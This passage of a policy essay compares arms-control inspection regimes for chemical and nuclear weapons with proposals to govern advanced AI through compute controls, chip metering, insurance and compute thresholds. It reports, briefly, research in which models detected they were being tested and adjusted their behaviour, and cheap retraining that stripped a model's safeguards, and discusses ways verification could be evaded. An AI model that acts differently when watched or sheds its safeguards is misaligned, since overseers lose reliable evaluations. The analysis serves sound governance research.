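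OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025) sorts those chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and companies produce Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities. Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

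Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of that stock in July 2023, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. Destroying declared weapons suited inspection well because inspectors could count shells and watch workers destroy their contents.

Checking industry is harder. OPCW (2025) reports 5,502 declared plants in 80 countries, of which 5,072 are large enough to inspect. The last column below shows how long it would take to visit every plant at the 2024 inspection rate.

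| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Time to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Only six of the 200 inspections included sampling and analysis. Trade records are also unreliable. The importing and exporting countries' reports disagreed on 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. Some of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but no nuclear inspector could accept so many. Countries traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, and 0.1% of that is more than two-fifths of the entire weapons stock Syria once declared.

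The OPCW therefore can't rely on accounting for quantities of material as the IAEA does. Its main advantage is that a laboratory can identify a banned chemical, or its breakdown products, from a small sample. The condition of measurable activity is met for identifying chemicals, but only weakly for measuring their quantity. The condition of controllable material is also partly met, since governments can restrict the listed chemicals but could hardly ban chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water.

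The threat has been fairly stable. Mustard gas dates from the First World War and sarin from the 1930s, and attackers have used both in Syria. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a novichok nerve agent in 2018, members added novichoks to Schedule 1. As with biology, insurers play no part in enforcing the ban.

### What Syria kept

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan, and other countries helped remove and destroy about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Without joint US and Russian pressure, Syria would probably have kept the chemicals.

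But Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its programme and continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors could see that its declaration was incomplete. They raised 26 problems with it and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's council can stop it. By late 2025, no member had asked for one, in Syria or anywhere else.

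Punishment was weak once Russia and the United States stopped cooperating. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW inquiry that had blamed Assad's forces for chemical attacks. No state has a veto in the OPCW, so its members could vote in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers and in 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights. The suspension took away Syria's vote in the OPCW, which was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival.

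Inspectors learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW has information on more than 100 that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026) reports that OPCW teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria regained its OPCW rights in July and destroyed 42 bombs in August. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reports that the bombs were unfilled. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could account for them.

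The use of chemical weapons is disputed in Ukraine as well as Syria. In 2024 OPCW laboratories found tear gas, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. The samples alone don't show who used it. In *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, Britain's Ministry of Defence accuses Russia of continuing to use chemical weapons.

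### Which conditions look necessary

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the OPCW | No inspectorate | Only within countries |
| Few actors and suppliers | Yes for fuel plants, less so for parts | No | No | Early on, but not by the 1990s |
| A bargain backed by the great powers | Yes, under strain | Yes, but weak on punishment | For the ban, not for inspection | No lasting one |
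| Controllable material | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Measurable activity | Yes, less so at large plants | Identity more than quantity | Very little | No |
| Insurance-backed enforcement | Reactor safety only | No | No | No |
| A stable threat | Yes for bomb material | Mostly | No | No |

With only four technologies to test seven conditions, this comparison can rule out some claims but can't prove a cause. The chemical case shows that inspection is possible even with many actors and suppliers, and none of the weapons treaties needed insurance-backed enforcement.

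The two conditions that look closest to necessary are a bargain that includes inspection and at least some measurable activity. The nuclear and chemical systems have both, while biology and encryption have neither. Central authority follows the same pattern, but it may be more a result than a cause. Governments created the OPCW because they had agreed on inspections, and the United States rejected a biological inspectorate partly because it doubted that inspectors could verify much. It is less clear whether a stable threat is necessary. It probably helped the chemical negotiators, but they also allowed for new threats by writing a broad ban and a way to update the lists.

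Controllable material was helpful but not essential for setting up chemical inspections, but it may be close to necessary for catching a state determined to hide an arsenal. Syria's chemical programme did not depend on anything as scarce as plutonium, and the OPCW could see much of what was missing from Syria's declaration only after the government changed.

The table also leaves out how much people want the technology. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had biological weapons programmes since 1900, with no more than ten active at once. They think this is mainly because the weapons have little military use, while other scholars give more weight to a taboo. The count could be too low, since intelligence agencies missed so much of the Soviet programme. But if it is roughly right, weak demand can keep a dangerous technology rare even without inspectors. Encryption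 was harder to keep rare because almost every company that did business online had a good reason to want it.

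## Which conditions are missing for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most advanced AI systems. It would inspect large projects, require audits and test whether systems met safety standards. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke in favour of a similar agency a few weeks later.

Afina and Lewis (2023) replied almost at once in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They pointed out that a bomb needs special materials and that inspectors can find even tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with uses throughout the economy, so they thought methods like the IAEA's would fail. They also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

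Their claim about evidence has held up less well than their claim about software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is evidence of a serious danger, though not of one on the scale of nuclear war.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no single event for a treaty to prevent, like a first bomb. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat it, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

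Much of the research depends less on the comparison between nuclear technology and AI than OpenAI's proposal did. In the review of 43 works, Hatz finds several uses of the comparison that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, including the Baruch Plan's attempt to lock in one country's lead, or cite the plans of 1946 as proof that governments can consider radical ideas. These uses are fair, but they don't establish whether inspection would work for AI, which depends on how many of the seven conditions hold.

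### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers find the weights by training the model, which means running enormous numbers of calculations over text, images and other data. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Writers on AI governance call the chips and their processing power "compute".

Compute is AI's best candidate for a controllable material because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. The finished chips are concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data that put the United States' share of the world's AI computing cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. Even sceptics such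 as Klyman and Piliero, in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), accept that a bomb and a large AI model both need physical inputs in limited supply.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers get some through. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Assuming each chip cost $30,000 and ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, that was about 5,300 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 55 days. EU law presumes a model to be especially risky at that level. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 18 months, while a company with 100,000 such chips would need a month. These estimates suggest that export controls slow a determined buyer but do not stop it.

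A chip is in some ways more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it makes the dangerous product without being used up. The same chips can be used by a drug company one month and for a forbidden project the next. But the weights of a finished model, unlike uranium, can be copied as easily as encryption software.

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A few enrichment plants | A few factories | Anyone who has a copy |
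| Cost of one more unit | High | High | Almost nothing |
| How an inspector recognises it | Radiation and isotopes | Markings and tests | No physical signature |
| After use | Gone, if the bomb explodes | Ready for another job | Unchanged |

Many developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which retraining a commercial model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. The company had kept that model's weights private but let customers retrain it, so the weakness isn't limited to models with published weights.

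The largest difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI models can be copied. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who made a detailed case for compute controls in 2024, list the release of model weights as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. They also point out that chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect.

### What an inspector could measure

Proposals for AI treaties mostly aim to measure computing, because models are hard to judge directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification. In one, the chip itself could issue a signed certificate of the work it has done. Others use separate equipment, such as taps on a data centre's network or sensors that estimate how much computing is taking place. Inspectors might also rerun part of a job and compare the results.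 The remaining layers rely on people, including whistleblowers.

Having several layers helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all of them would miss it would be

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

The 50 per cent figure is invented, and real layers would often fail together. A secret data centre, for example, would escape several layers at once because it would have no inspectors' taps or sensors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) draws this lesson from Iraq, where the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. It proposes remote video inspections of data centres as a cheap addition to visits, but warns that smugglers may be able to forge serial numbers.

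Many of the most useful tools for governing AI compute don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Governments could use export controls, power monitoring and physical inspection now. Chips that count their own operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches would matter most for a treaty, but all three need more research.

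Space on the chip doesn't seem to be the obstacle. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors in each block. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

Ansari doubts that blocks this small could resist a skilled attacker. But he thinks the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. Evidence of tampering may be enough, as with an IAEA seal, because even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a government planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip.

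Software can tell AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if training runs are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training runs, and the software is equally accurate for both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. Nobody has properly tested the software against users who are trying to hide their training runs. A developer could also divide a large run into many small ones. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have passed as 58 separate jobs.

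All these methods measure how much computing takes place, but not what a model can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, thinks the difficulty of judging capability is the main reason an "IAEA for AI" would struggle. He argues that judging a capability, unlike counting material, requires an inspector as capable as the people or systems under inspection. The consultants of 1946 had a similar worry about nuclear plants. Accounting largely solved it, because inspectors could weigh uranium without understanding every process in the building.

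Rost's claim is too strong for some tests. A weak chess player can record who won a game, and someone who can't write software can often see that it works. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because a test shows only what the model did during the test. Rost cites research in which models could detect with up to 80 per cent accuracy that they were being tested, and adjusted their behaviour. Operators of a nuclear plant can also act differently during an inspection, but the IAEA has seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits.

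Physical measurements also give rivals evidence they can both accept. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Researchers hope to determine an AI model's abilities in a similar way, by examining its internal workings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says these methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

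A ban on research would be harder still to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the ideas behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half the ideas had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every computer that small. Developers usually need bigger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and those experiments are easier to notice. Scher also thinks that only tens of thousands of people could advance the field, so inspectors might do better to watch people than machines. His list of 28 possible methods includes interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and sting operations. Such monitoring would be much more intrusive than counting plutonium, and it would become less useful as AI systems take over the research.

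### Authority without a treaty

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over advanced AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model normally has to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. But it depends largely on what companies tell it. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to verify the training compute a developer reports.

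The United States relies more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. INPO's standards for reactor operators were voluntary too, but the government could close a plant that ignored them.

American states have passed binding laws, though fairly light ones. California requires large developers to disclose their safeguards and report serious incidents, but Rost notes that the law gives the state no power over whether a company releases a model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developers agree.

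A bargain backed by the great powers would have to include the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. Even a modest channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it involves far less cooperation than the shared treaty drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union produced in the 1960s.

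According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that those drafts were possible because the superpowers had reached a point where each could destroy the other, and both gained if nobody else got the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

The NPT also restricted its sponsors less than an AI treaty might. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons while restraining other countries, but a treaty that limits the most powerful AI models would restrain the United States and China while they are still competing to build them. A narrower deal to keep dangerous models from terrorists seems more realistic, since neither government gains if terrorists have them.

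Inspection would still be sensitive. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no line between civil and military use, because a system that helps design a medicine could also help someone make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but inspectors can at least measure the enrichment level. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI is probably in the hardest category, because its uses are difficult to tell apart and close inspection would reveal many of a country's business and military secrets.

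Remote off-switches would create a similar dispute, because chip-making countries could use the switches to pressure the countries that buy from them. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to approve certain operations. This might reassure buyers, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### A few leaders and many followers

The most advanced part of the AI industry meets the condition of few actors and suppliers fairly well. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of the market for models that businesses access online. A regulator could know all three companies well. But they are private companies in a fast-growing market, whereas early nuclear programmes belonged to governments. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

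Other developers follow the leaders closely and publish their models' weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these "open-weight" models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a gap closer to a year. These estimates depend on which tests are used, and a model that matches the leader on a well-known test may be weaker at other work.

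A rule that covers only the leading companies therefore gives us roughly as much time as others take to catch up. A few months can still be useful. For example, if a new model can find flaws in every web browser, the browser makers can use it to fix those flaws before everyone else has a similar model.

Restricting open-weight models would also have drawbacks. Gomes cites a survey that found public data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries, and argues that open-weight models let the rest run AI on their own terms. He thinks that if governments simply cut off this access, users would turn to unsupervised sources. Countries that can already download capable models also have less reason than the NPT's non-nuclear members to accept a treaty that offers access in exchange for limits.

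Chip controls work best if training needs one large data centre. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across several continents. The leading models are far larger, and it is unclear whether this method can work at that scale. If it does, inspectors will lose the main thing they can see, which is the large data centre.

### Insurance for a risk that few will cover

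Insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that removes generative AI from general liability cover, and regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. Specialist companies now sell separate AI cover with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

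An insurer that writes a $50 million policy has even less reason to prevent a catastrophe than reactor insurers do. The same report describes a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage, of which the insurer would pay 0.05 per cent. A $5 billion policy would raise its share to only 5 per cent.

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the leading AI developers should form a mutual insurer, as reactor operators did with NEIL. AI shares only some of the conditions that helped NEIL.

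| What helped the nuclear mutual | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small number of large customers | Yes |
| Fear of one another's accidents | Probably, since one disaster could turn the public against all of them |
| A law that settles who pays | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No |
| An inspection body tied to the policy | No |
| A technology that changes slowly | No |

Liability is the easiest of these for governments to change, although the EU abandoned a proposed AI liability law in early 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) suggests following the Price-Anderson Act by capping liability to encourage developers to adopt certified safety practices. It also proposes holding developers liable for some misuse by others, as nuclear operators are when they fail to guard their plants properly.

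A small mutual would also concentrate the cost. American reactor operators would spread a bill of about $15 billion over 95 reactors, but five AI developers sharing the same bill would owe $3 billion each. Google could afford that more easily than a younger company, but it would have less need for the mutual. Trout expects the largest companies to prefer "captives", subsidiaries that insure their own parents and provide no independent check. In his longer study, he concludes that a specialised mutual is unlikely unless the law requires developers to carry catastrophe insurance (he would also bar captives).

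Nobody has much data on AI catastrophes, but Trout argues that nuclear insurers faced the same problem. In the 1970s they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor each year, while the estimate in a government report was one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure remarkably accurate, but the United States has had only one meltdown at a large reactor since then, which is weak evidence for either number. Insurers can at least test an AI system cheaply by trying to make it fail, which they can't do with a reactor.

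The speed of change is a bigger obstacle. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an insurer that sells a one-year policy will end the year covering systems that can handle tasks eight times as long as when the policy began. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that leads developers to act more safely. For catastrophes, the low policy limits and the lack of laws support their doubt so far.

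### A threshold that moves

The IAEA has used 8 kg as its planning figure for plutonium since 1977. A limit on compute ages much faster, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If C₀ is 10²⁶ operations and there is a threefold gain each year, the same capability needs 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three years later, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 5,300 smuggled chips in the earlier example would take 18 months to complete the 10²⁶ run and 20 days to complete the smaller one.

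Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to a capability that initially requires 10²⁶ operations.

| Time to halve | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until it needs less than 10²⁵ |
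|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |

After three years the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 25, so a regulator can't safely fix a schedule of adjustments in advance. The estimate is also based on models released up to 2023. More recent work that Scher cites finds that the benefit of several important improvements depends on the size of the training run, so a small developer may gain less than the average.

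Prices have fallen even faster. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in two years. That drop reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, and it applies to running a finished model, so it doesn't show how quickly a training threshold goes out of date. But lower running costs let more people use a dangerous model once someone has trained it.

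Developers can also get around a fixed threshold. A company could train a large "teacher" model, keep it private, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays under the threshold. Users can let a model calculate for longer before it answers, which often improves the result and doesn't count as training.

It isn't obvious whether regulators should lower or raise the threshold. To keep catching the same capability, they would have to lower it every year, which would bring more and more harmless projects under supervision. To catch mainly models with new abilities, they should raise it as the largest models grow. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years, and that some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. A government that wanted to do both would have to monitor a range of compute that widens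 every year. In the threefold example, the gap between the compute needed for the original capability and the compute behind the largest models would grow to about 1,700-fold (27 × 64) in three years.

Regulators can supplement a compute threshold with tests of what a model can do. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. But these decisions require inspectors to judge capability, which is the task they are weakest at.

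### What governments could still build

| Condition | AI in autumn 2026 | Could governments build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Legal powers in the EU, no international inspectorate | Yes |
| Few actors and suppliers | Few chipmakers and leading developers, many followers | They can prolong it, mainly for chips |
| A bargain backed by the great powers | Talks between the United States and China | Yes, if both want one |
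| Controllable material | Chips partly, published weights not at all | For chips only |
| Measurable activity | The amount of computing better than what a model can do | Partly, after years of engineering |
| Insurance-backed enforcement | Small policies and growing exclusions | Yes, through liability and insurance law |
| A stable threat | No | No, though they can update the rules more often |

Better measurement would take the longest to build. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would by then need between 2.4 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²². Old chips without meters could easily perform that many. Metering would therefore come too late to contain what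 AI can do now, and would mainly help governments supervise the largest models of the 2030s. Chip production may also have spread to more countries by then, so delay makes the project harder.

Metering would raise p, the chance of timely detection, but no chip design can determine q, the chance of punishment after detection. For AI, q depends on whether the United States and China would punish their own companies or accept a penalty from each other.

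Governments can't recall weights that a developer has published, and they could slow the gains in efficiency only by restricting research, which is the activity inspectors would find hardest to see. They have a better chance before a release, when the weights may exist only on one company's computers. The weights are then still scarce, and a thief has to get past the company's security. Protecting them doesn't require new chips or a treaty. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A government could likewise post inspectors at a handful of AI companies to check the security of the weights and the tests before release. The inspectors would have little influence over a foreign developer that publishes a similar model a few months later.
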